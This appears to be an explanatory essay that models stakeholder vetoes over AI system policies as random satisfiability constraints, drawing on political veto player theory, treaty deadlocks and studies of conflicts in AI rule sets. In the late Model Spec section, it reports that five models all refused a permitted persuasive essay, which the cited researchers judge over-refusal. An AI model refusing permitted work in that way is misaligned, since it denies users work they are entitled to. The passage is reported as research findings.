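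OpenAI's algorithms are no closer to practical use. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the faster of the two tries every policy unless the list has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ choices and clauses. For random three-literal lists at the threshold, Dias and Lima found that the proof guarantees no gain over trying every policy until the number of choices, written in binary, has more than 500 billion digits.

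### What a panel's computer can handle

For a system with 20 yes/no choices, a computer can test every policy. With 100 choices there are about $10^{30}$ policies, far too many to test, but older algorithms avoid testing most of them. Majdoddin cites a guarantee of at most about $2^{0.4092n}$ steps for deciding any three-literal list with $n$ choices. For 100 choices, that is about two trillion steps, or some 35 minutes at a billion steps per second, if we ignore smaller factors in the running time. For 150 choices, the same calculation gives a limit of almost a century.

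These limits are for the worst possible list, and random lists of this size are much easier. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the threshold for systems of up to 100 choices on 1990s computers, which could not have finished the work if each list had taken two trillion steps. An ordinary solver can therefore handle a panel of 85 stakeholders with five three-literal vetoes each, which is about the threshold for 100 choices. Computing time becomes a serious obstacle for much larger systems whose vetoes are long or numerous and spread evenly over the choices.

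All of this assumes that a policy is a written list of answers, so that checking a clause means looking up $k$ of them. A trained neural network has no such list. To find out whether it hands every urgent case to a nurse, someone has to test it on many conversations, which can miss a failure, or prove how it behaves in every possible conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues assign that proof to the verifier in a guaranteed-safe system. A solver might find answers that satisfy 400 vetoes in seconds, but the designer would still have to train a network to give those answers and show that it does.

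## When no policy passes every veto, how few must be set aside?

A panel whose vetoes rule out every policy may still be very close to agreement. For example, the health-advice chatbot's deadlock ends if any one of the four stakeholders sets aside their veto. A designer who can't add policies to the menu will want to know the fewest vetoes that must be set aside.

### Counting broken vetoes

The minimum violation count is the smallest number of clauses that any policy breaks. Vorobyev's 4.268 bound is based on this count. If the best policy breaks 20 clauses, it becomes compliant when those 20 are set aside. Setting aside any 19 clauses is not enough, because every policy would still break at least one of the rest.

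Adding a clause raises the minimum number of broken clauses by at most one, because a policy that was best before can break at most one more. Vorobyev notes that the minimum rises exactly when every best policy breaks the new clause. As in OpenAI's proof, this requires every choice in the clause to be frozen at the wrong answer, here across all the best policies. For a random three-literal clause, the chance of this is about one in 64 when half the choices are frozen, and it can't exceed one in eight.

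The minimum violation count therefore rises gradually from zero, even where the chance of a compliant policy drops in a sudden step.

### Just above the threshold

Suppose a system has 1,000 choices and 5,000 random three-literal clauses. The predicted threshold is about 4,267 clauses, so a designer who removes clauses at random has to take out about 733.

The designer can set aside far fewer clauses by first finding a policy that passes 4,267 of them. That policy doesn't depend on the other 733, so it breaks each of those with probability one in eight, and the designer has to set aside only about 92. The minimum is probably lower, because the designer could instead choose a policy by considering all 5,000 clauses together.

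For a lower limit, Coppersmith, Gamarnik and colleagues (2003), in *Random MAX SAT, Random MAX CUT, and Their Phase Transitions*, extend the first-moment bound to policies that break a few clauses. With $n$ choices and $m$ clauses, the expected number of policies that break exactly $\ell$ clauses is

$$2^n\binom{m}{\ell}\left(\frac18\right)^{\ell}\left(\frac78\right)^{m-\ell}.$$

If the sum of these numbers over all $\ell$ up to 20 is close to zero, the best policy almost certainly breaks more than 20 clauses. This test gives no information below 5.19 clauses per choice. The table's lower limit for 5,000 clauses (5 per choice) therefore comes from the inequality behind Vorobyev's 4.268 bound, with each coin in that proof given a 35% chance of "false". All the figures apply densities for large systems to 1,000 choices.

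| Clauses | Clauses to remove blindly | Clauses a random policy breaks | Fewest clauses any policy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 733 | 625 | 6 to 92 |
| 6,000 | 1,733 | 750 | 23 to 217 |
| 10,000 | 5,733 | 1,250 | 227 to 717 |
| 20,000 | 15,733 | 2,500 | 954 to 1,967 |

The ranges are wide, and the cavity method narrows them only close to the threshold. *The random K-satisfiability problem* used it to predict that the minimum number of vetoes set aside becomes positive at 4.267 clauses per choice. A simpler calculation, which treated all the best policies as one group, had wrongly put this point at 5.18. Battaglia, Kolář and Zecchina report in *Minimizing energy below the glass thresholds* that the better calculation is reliable only up to 4.39 clauses per choice. Beyond that, the groups of best policies split into groups within groups, and an accurate prediction has to account for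 every level.

For two-literal clauses, Coppersmith and colleagues proved a tighter bound: in a large system with $1+\varepsilon$ clauses per choice, the smallest number of clauses that must be set aside is at most about $\varepsilon^3/3$ per choice. With 10,000 choices and 12,000 clauses, a designer who removes clauses at random must remove about 2,000, but one who chooses them well needs to remove at most about 27.

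These small numbers assume that the designer can wait for the whole list. Coppersmith and colleagues also studied a designer who must rule on each two-literal clause as it arrives and can accept one only by permanently settling an answer that satisfies it. The best strategy is to accept every clause possible while settling as few answers as possible. With 1,000 choices and 1,000 clauses, a designer using this strategy rejects about 42. If the designer sees the whole list first, the expected number to set aside at this density stays bounded however large the system is.

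### The seven-eighths limit

A random policy satisfies seven eighths of three-literal clauses on average, so every list has a policy that satisfies at least that share. On a very long random list, even the best policy does little better. The first-moment calculation shows that the best policy must break more than half as many clauses as a random policy when there are more than about 32 clauses per choice, and more than 90% as many when there are more than about 940.

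The advantage over a random policy grows with the square root of the density. Suppose a designer makes the choices one at a time, and 100 clauses depend on the next one. About half will need "yes" and half "no", with a typical imbalance of ten. Siding with the majority satisfies about four more clauses than a coin toss would. With four times as many clauses, the gain doubles, so it is a smaller share of the total.

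Panchenko (2016), in *On the K-sat model with large number of clauses*, proved the exact form of this correction. For three-literal clauses at density $\alpha$, the fewest broken clauses per choice is

$$\frac{\alpha}{8}-c\sqrt{\alpha},$$

with an error of at most order $\alpha^{1/3}$. Coppersmith and colleagues had shown that the constant $c$ lies between 0.17 and 0.39. A physics calculation by Crisanti, Leuzzi and Parisi, in *The 3-SAT problem with large number of clauses*, puts the point where the two terms cancel at 7.11 clauses per choice, which makes $c$ almost exactly one third.

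At 100 clauses per choice, the best policy would then satisfy about 90.8% of the clauses, compared with 87.5% for a random one. At 20 clauses per choice, the formula predicts about 1,009 broken clauses for 1,000 choices, near the bottom of the range in the table. At 10 clauses per choice, it predicts 196, which is below the proven minimum of 227, so it is unreliable for lists near the threshold. Panchenko's error bound guarantees that the correction outweighs the error only at densities of the order of $8^6$, or about 262,000.

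When clauses are long, tolerating very few violations allows many more vetoes. *On the Maximum Satisfiability of Random Formulas* proves that the first-moment calculation becomes accurate as clauses get longer, and its bounds are already very tight at ten literals. A random policy breaks, on average, one ten-literal clause in 1,024. If the designer may break one in 2,048, the limit rises from about 709 clauses per choice to about 4,600.

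### Overriding clauses or overriding people

If a stakeholder with several vetoes counts as overridden when a policy breaks any one of them, the policy that breaks the fewest vetoes may not override the fewest stakeholders.

Suppose a different chatbot could have three features: keeping transcripts, sharing usage data and recording patients' identities. The hospital requires transcripts, and it requires identities if transcripts are kept. A research group requires shared data, and it requires identities if data is shared. A privacy advocate forbids all three features. The three parties have seven vetoes in total.

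| Keeps transcripts | Shares data | Records identities | Vetoes broken | Parties overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 3 | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 4 | 3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |

Switching everything off breaks the fewest vetoes but overrides both the hospital and the research group. Switching everything on overrides only the privacy advocate, but does so on every point.

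The gap between the two goals depends on how many vetoes each person brings. If 1,000 stakeholders bring five random three-literal clauses each, a designer with 1,000 choices can start with a policy that satisfies 853 stakeholders, about as many as the threshold allows. The other 147 hold 735 clauses, and the policy breaks about 92 of them. For each of these stakeholders, the policy satisfies all five clauses with probability $(7/8)^5$, or 51%, so it overrides about 72 people, about half as many as excluding all 147 would.

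If 250 stakeholders bring 20 clauses each, the total number of clauses is the same, but the designer gains much less. A policy that satisfies 213 stakeholders still breaks only about 92 of the 740 clauses brought by the other 37. But it has only a 7% chance of satisfying all 20 clauses from any one of those 37, so it overrides about 34 of them.

### When most small groups can agree

If policies vary by degree and each stakeholder's requirement is convex, agreement within small groups guarantees that one policy satisfies a definite share of the whole panel. Helly's theorem covers the case where every group of $d+1$ stakeholders can agree, with $d$ the number of adjustable settings. The fractional Helly theorem, which Meir Katchalski and Andy Liu proved in 1979, covers the case where only some groups can. If a share $a$ of all groups of $d+1$ can agree, then some policy satisfies at least a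 share

$$b=1-(1-a)^{1/(d+1)}$$

of all stakeholders. Gil Kalai later proved this formula, which is the best possible. Katchalski and Liu's original guarantee was smaller.

With one setting, each requirement is an interval on a line, and counting the overlaps shows why such a guarantee exists. When two intervals overlap, the overlap begins at the left end of one of them. Suppose there are 100 stakeholders, and 75% of their 4,950 pairs can agree. Then about 3,712 overlaps begin at only 100 left ends, so at least 38 begin at the same one. The policy at that point satisfies the stakeholder whose interval begins there and at least 38 others, for a total of at least 39.

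Kalai's formula improves this to half the panel. It can't be much higher, because if 50 stakeholders accept anything and the other 50 each insist on a different exact setting, slightly more than 75% of the pairs can agree, but no policy satisfies more than 51 people.

The guarantee weakens as policies gain settings. Lotteries over three options have two dimensions, so if 90% of all groups of three stakeholders can agree on a lottery, some lottery satisfies at least 54% of all stakeholders. With ten settings, if 90% of all groups of eleven can agree on a policy, some policy is guaranteed to satisfy only 19%.

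The formula describes the worst case, and a policy can satisfy a larger share of the requirements when they are random. For the random half-spaces with ten settings, about 1,023 in 1,024 groups of eleven share a direction, so the theorem guarantees that some direction satisfies at least 47% of the panel. But for any direction of change, either it or its opposite satisfies at least half the panel.

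### Finding the best compromise

Finding the policy that satisfies the most clauses is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every list would also give fast methods for many other hard problems, including 3-SAT. This is true even when each clause has only two literals, although a computer can then quickly decide whether any policy satisfies all of them. For three-literal clauses, Coppersmith and colleagues cite Johan Håstad's proof that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy more than seven eighths of the largest possible number.

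Choo and colleagues show that finding the lottery that the most stakeholders accept is also NP-hard, even when the designer knows every score and minimum.

If only a few people have to be overridden, Helly's theorem makes the search manageable, because any deadlock over lotteries already exists within a small group. The designer must override at least one member of that group, so they can try each in turn, look for a conflict among the people who remain, and repeat. With ten options and three people to override, this takes at most 1,111 linear programs, however large the panel is. This method works badly for evenly spread random clauses, whose smallest conflict cores can contain hundreds of vetoes or more.

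Simple search methods often miss the best policy. *The random K-satisfiability problem* describes a list of 42,000 three-literal clauses on 10,000 choices, which is below the threshold. A search that changed one choice at a time and never increased the number of broken clauses repeatedly got stuck with about 48 broken, although other methods found policies that broke none.

Battaglia and colleagues ran experiments just above the threshold, with 100,000 choices and 429,000 clauses. WalkSat, a widely used program that mixes helpful changes with random ones, was still well above the predicted minimum after ten billion changes. It came much closer when a version of survey propagation first set most of the choices, provided it could also undo earlier decisions.

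### Some vetoes matter more than others

Minimizing the number of violations gives every veto equal weight. The chosen policy might therefore violate a veto on advice that could kill a patient in order to satisfy two vetoes on the chatbot's greeting. Stakeholders also have an incentive to split one demand into several, because ignoring that demand then counts as several violations.

A designer can give each veto a weight and look for the policy with the lowest total weight of broken vetoes. Somebody then has to choose the weights, and any finite weight turns a veto into a preference, because enough minor vetoes can together outweigh it.

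Another option is to respect every serious veto and count only violations of the rest. With random clauses, this may require few extra violations. In the example with 5,000 clauses, the designer can choose which 4,267 to satisfy first, so the roughly 92 broken clauses can all come from the 733 least serious. This assumes that a clause's seriousness is unrelated to the choices and answers it contains. If the serious vetoes all concern the same few features, they may conflict, and then the designer can't respect them all.

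## Do real vetoes and AI rule sets behave like random constraints?

Legislatures and treaty conferences have long worked under vetoes, and political scientists have counted how many changes pass. Published rule sets for AI models are newer, but researchers have already searched one for contradictions. In both settings, conflict seems rarer than it would be if everyone's demands were independent and equally likely to favor or oppose a given choice.

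### Veto players and absorption

The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced veto player theory in 1995 to compare how easily different political systems can change their policies. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A new law in Greece needs only parliament's agreement. In the United States it needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the President.

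Each player has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it, so they accept any policy that is closer than the status quo. On a map with two policy dimensions, these policies fill a circle centred on the ideal, with the status quo on its edge. The changes that everyone accepts lie where all the circles overlap, an area Tsebelis calls the winset. The winset is the safe set that results when each player vetoes any policy they don't prefer to the status quo, and like any safe set, it can't grow when a player is added.

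Suppose a chatbot keeps transcripts for 30 days. A hospital would like 60 days and so accepts anything between 30 and 90. A research group would like 100 and accepts anything between 30 and 170. Together they accept 30 to 90. Giving a veto to an insurer whose ideal is 80 days leaves that range the same, because the insurer accepts anything between 30 and 130. Giving one to a privacy advocate whose ideal is 10 days rules out any change from the current 30 days.

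The insurer's veto has no effect because its ideal lies between the other two. Tsebelis says that the existing players absorb such a newcomer. In any number of dimensions, they absorb anyone whose ideal lies inside the region that their own ideals enclose. To see why, suppose the existing players all prefer some policy $X$ to the status quo, but the newcomer doesn't. Consider the plane halfway between $X$ and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them. The existing players' ideals are all on $X$'s side of this plane, so the region they enclose is too. The newcomer's ideal isn't on that side, so it lies outside the region.

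In the menu model with independent verdicts, the hundredth stakeholder removes as large a share of the remaining policies as the first. Absorption makes later stakeholders matter much less, at least when policies vary along one dimension. If all ideals are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the ideal of a newcomer to a group of $N$ falls outside the existing range with probability $2/(N+1)$. That is 67% for the third stakeholder, 18% for the eleventh and 2% for the hundred-and-first. But with ten adjustable settings, it takes 11 ideals to enclose any volume, so a panel of ten or fewer absorbs no newcomers.

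In France, the President's power to refuse government decrees can matter under one government and not under the next. It adds nothing when the President belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

Research on veto players usually concerns the size of the winset. For example, *Veto players in presidential regimes* measures it as a share of all possible policies, on the assumption that a larger winset makes change more likely.

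A designer who can search the whole space needs only one acceptable policy, so a small winset is a problem mainly for panels that consider a few proposals. If the winset contains several policies, whoever makes the proposal can choose the one they prefer.

### Coalitions and reforms

Players can gain or lose vetoes by changing how they organise. Tsebelis describes a parliament of five equal parties in which any three can pass a law. No party has a veto, because the others can form a majority without it. If three parties form a stable coalition, each of them gains a veto, and the winset shrinks to the changes that all three accept.

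Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, tested the theory on about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over about 20 years, starting in the mid-1980s. Research assistants found the reforms by reading more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and over 200 by the OECD.

Angelova and colleagues used election manifestos to place each governing party on a left–right scale. They compared the number of reforms in each country and year with the distance between the leftmost and rightmost parties in government. They used this distance instead of the number of parties because any reform that both of these parties accept should also be acceptable to the parties between them. They also controlled for recessions, elections, changes of government and lasting differences between countries.

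Across all governments, the distance between parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. It mattered only in minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any party left. In these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year for the most united cabinets to about 14 for the most divided. An oversized coalition can outvote at least one of its members, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it, so in both cases the list of governing parties is a poor guide to who holds a veto.

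The distance between a government and its predecessors had an effect of similar size. Angelova and colleagues predict about 18 reforms a year for governments closest to the previous policy position and 25 for those furthest from it. This fits the geometry of the winset, because moving the status quo further from everyone's ideals enlarges all the circles.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Tsebelis tested the theory on 75 labour laws in 15 countries and found that, with all types of government combined, greater distance between parties was associated with significantly fewer laws. When he analysed each type separately, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. Angelova and colleagues, who report these results, also cite a study of Irish bills that found a marginal effect and a study of international labour conventions that found none.

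Vetoes would block far more changes if parties' positions were random. If each party were equally likely to want a move to the left or to the right on every issue, a second party would block half of all changes and a third would block half of the rest. The most divided minimal winning cabinets still made two thirds as many reforms as the most united ones, probably in part because parties choose partners they can work with and so tend to accept or reject the same changes. They can also trade concessions, such as a tax cut for a pension increase, and agree on a package whose parts they would reject separately.

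The comparison is rough because the data include only reforms that governments made. A year without reforms could mean that the winset was empty, that nobody wanted a change, or that negotiations took too long. The results show that disagreement among parties with real vetoes slows reform, but they don't show how often no acceptable reform existed.

### A deadlock and an agreement

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states and works by consensus, even when it decides what to negotiate. After its talks on a nuclear test ban ended in 1996, it produced no treaty for more than 25 years. In 2009 its members agreed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, but Pakistan then blocked the talks, objecting that a ban on new production would leave India with a larger stock.

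The governments of the European Community reached a lasting unanimous agreement after a long deadlock. From the 1960s, an informal arrangement called the Luxembourg compromise made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote on laws. According to Tsebelis, this left the Community unable to take significant decisions until the mid-1980s. All twelve governments then accepted the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987 and allowed a qualified majority to pass many laws. Hundreds of laws followed, and the Community completed its single market within five years.

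The number of vetoes explains little of the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 independent policies and each party accepts any given policy with 90% probability. With twelve parties holding vetoes, at least one policy is almost certainly acceptable to all of them, and with 65 parties the chance is still 65%. The Community had only six members when unanimity became the norm and twelve when they agreed to limit it.

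Correlation between states' preferences could explain more. In the one-factor model with a correlation of one half, 65 like-minded states would all accept about 15 of 1,000 possible treaties. If one of the 65 tended to dislike what the others liked, the expected number would fall to about 0.2. Pakistan's opposition resembles this case, although real states don't divide so neatly.

The structure of the demands also matters. Pakistan wanted a treaty to deal with existing stocks, and other nuclear powers did not. If neither side gives way, their demands form a conflict core on a single issue, and changing the rest of the treaty doesn't help. The Single European Act changed what each government had to approve, so a government might expect to gain from the single market overall even if it lost some votes under the new rules. As with lotteries, parties can accept a mixture that benefits them on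 average even if they would veto some of its parts.

Opposed interests on a central issue therefore explain the deadlock better than the number of states does. But two cases are too few to separate the effects of correlation from those of structure, especially when a lone opponent objects to a single issue.

More recent talks have had similar difficulties. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports on a failed attempt to agree on the state of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology, the treaty's three main subjects. A final document that covers all three can therefore fail over a dispute about any one.

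UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement only to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from countries including the US and Russia led to a weaker text that left open whether future rules would be legally binding. A vague enough text can satisfy everyone, just as a chatbot that does nothing satisfies every prohibition.

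When treaty talks fail, the existing rules remain in force. An AI system that receives a request has no such neutral fallback, because refusing or staying silent may also break a rule.

### When an AI system breaks its rules

An AI system may break a rule because no response would have satisfied all the rules, because it missed a response that would have, or because its designer and its judges read the rules differently. Only the first is direct evidence that the safe set is empty. A policy has to specify what the system does in every situation, so one situation with no compliant response rules out every policy.

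Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which of these happened. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, warn that an AI system given contradictory requirements may produce something plausible, whereas an experienced software developer might question them.

Tests with up to ten compatible instructions, like those of Harada and colleagues, isolate missed responses, because a compliant one always exists.

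Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested models against a much longer set of rules that might conflict. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, such as diplomatic cooperation. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. They also created versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

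Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the whole document and voted on every response. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind. The last column, calculated from the second, shows the highest rate at which all five models would fail if their failures were independent.

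| Requests | At least one model fails | All five fail | All five fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 0.00004% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 0.01% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Failures are clearly concentrated on certain requests, some of which may have no compliant answer. In one example, a request for risky information could have had a legitimate research purpose. Answering it would conflict with the safety rules, and refusing would conflict with the instruction to assume good intentions.

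The models may also share tendencies that make them miss the same compliant answer. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke rules about presenting any point of view, and they note that the Model Spec tells models to fulfill a comparable request for a tobacco company's business plan. If that reading is right, a compliant response existed and every model missed it. The 5.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often the rules contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to force trade-offs, so ordinary conversations should produce fewer such failures.

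When rules conflict, someone else decides. Tsebelis argues that courts gain freedom when veto players can't agree on a law, as the European Court of Justice did while the Council needed unanimity. AI models seem to gain similar freedom. Zhang and colleagues found that where the Model Spec gave unclear guidance, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Gemini leaned towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok leaned towards efficiency.

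### Different readings of the same rules

The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed about what the Model Spec required. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted a response because everything in it was correct, while another considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy.

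For 9.7% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, none of the five responses satisfied a majority of the three judges. When each judge had a veto, the figure rose to 49.4%. The rules and responses were the same, so the increase came entirely from the stricter voting rule. Each request had only five responses, and a sixth might have satisfied all three judges.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how differences in interpretation grow with the number of requirements. Two AI agents separately read the rules on who could join a clinical trial. One wrote the numerical limits into a formal specification, and the other wrote them into a program without seeing the specification's limits. A proof checker then tested whether the program always gave the same verdict as the specification.

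When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the agents agreed on 54 of 91 documents, or 59.3%. The rate fell steeply as documents became more complex.

| Numerical requirements in the specification | Documents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 42 | 78.6% |
| 4–7 | 36 | 52.8% |
| 8 or more | 13 | 15.4% |

The first two rows are close to what independent errors would produce. If the agents read each requirement the same way 89% of the time, they would agree on 79% of documents with two requirements, about 53% of those with five or six, and 31% of those with ten. The observed rate for ten requirements is lower, at 15.4%, but it is based on only 13 documents, of which the agents agreed on two.

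This decline resembles the falling chance that one given policy passes every veto. It doesn't show that longer documents are more likely to contradict themselves. Part of the disagreement comes from the design, since Maji told one agent to read literally and the other to infer what the trial's authors intended. A newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34.4% of documents, so newer models did not remove the problem.

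Maji classified 26.4% of the documents in the GPT-4.1-mini test as contradictions between the agents, but some of these readings are compatible. "Over 18" and "18 or over" count as a contradiction, although a 30-year-old satisfies both. In another document, one agent required patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. If both readings were vetoes, nobody could join the trial, even though the original text may have been consistent. Stakeholders who agree on a rule's wording can also create an empty safe set if they interpret it differently.

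Agreement doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. Across four pairs of models, the agents initially agreed on 144 specifications, and one of these set conditions that no patient could meet.

Other work confirms that informal requirements are hard to formalize. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI auditors checked specifications that other AI systems had written for real software problems. The auditors rejected a third to a half when writing the specification was a separate task, and nearly two thirds when the system had to do the whole job. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a rule text with models from different companies, because related models share biases and may agree on a reading even when the text is ambiguous.

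### Searching for situations with no compliant response

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested directly for cases where no response would comply. They studied the text of the August 2026 Model Spec rather than the behaviour of models. With the help of an AI system, they divided the text into 405 rules, each with a condition under which it applies and a requirement the model must then meet.

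The Model Spec gives every rule one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones when they conflict. Xie and colleagues therefore looked only for conflicts within a level, which reduced the 81,810 possible pairs of rules to about 27,600. They grouped related rules and asked Claude Opus 5 to search each group five times. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a specific situation in which both rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the conflict.

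The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five:

- A local law may require a model to omit information and forbid it to mention the omission. The Model Spec tells the model both to obey such laws and to disclose legally required omissions.
- A user asks for comments on a piece of broken code and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs.
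- A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule forbids comments, and another requires the model to point out false premises.
- A user asks for a fictional speech in favour of slavery. One rule requires the model to condemn human rights violations, and another tells it not to impose its views on creative work.
- A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks for reassurance. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

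The last case is a doubtful example of an empty safe set, because a model that withholds the reassurance obeys the ban on flattery without violating a rule that merely permits politeness. In the other four, if both rules are vetoes, no policy can comply with the whole document. OpenAI doesn't treat all of these rules that strictly. For instance, the rule about code requires only that it "typically" run, which leaves room for exceptions. The Model Spec's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

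Five conflicts are few for a document of this length. Xie and colleagues sorted the rules into 45 topics, and their figures imply at least 1,400 pairs of rules with the same topic and level, counting a pair once for each topic it shares. If both rules in each pair unconditionally demanded a random answer, yes or no, to the same question, about 700 pairs would conflict. We should expect fewer conflicts than that because each topic covers many questions, but the gap suggests that the rules are far more consistent than random ones.

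Exceptions and examples account for some of this consistency. When Xie and colleagues asked the same model to report conflicts without the three-part justification, it returned 221 candidates, but only three were genuine. In most of the others, the document already resolved the conflict or a single response could satisfy both rules.

Users can also make conditional rules stricter. "If the user asks for code, it must run" is a clause with two literals, but the user controls the first. Once the user asks for code, the rule becomes unconditional. As random rules are added, unconditional ones conflict much sooner than longer clauses do, and without a sudden step. A rule set for a public chatbot may therefore run into conflicts earlier and more gradually than the length of its clauses suggests.

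The search could also have missed conflicts. Xie and colleagues looked only for conflicting pairs, so their method would not detect rules like the health-advice chatbot's four vetoes, which conflict only when all four are combined. They also compared rules only within the groups they had formed. Five is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count, even allowing for the doubtful case.

Of these studies, only the one by Xie and colleagues directly tests whether a compliant response exists. It covers one document by one company, which had good reason to keep its rules consistent, so it can't show how the risk of conflict grows as more parties add vetoes. Researchers could measure that by asking many stakeholders to write hard requirements independently, combining the requirements into lists of increasing length, and searching for situations in which no response meets every requirement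 on a list.
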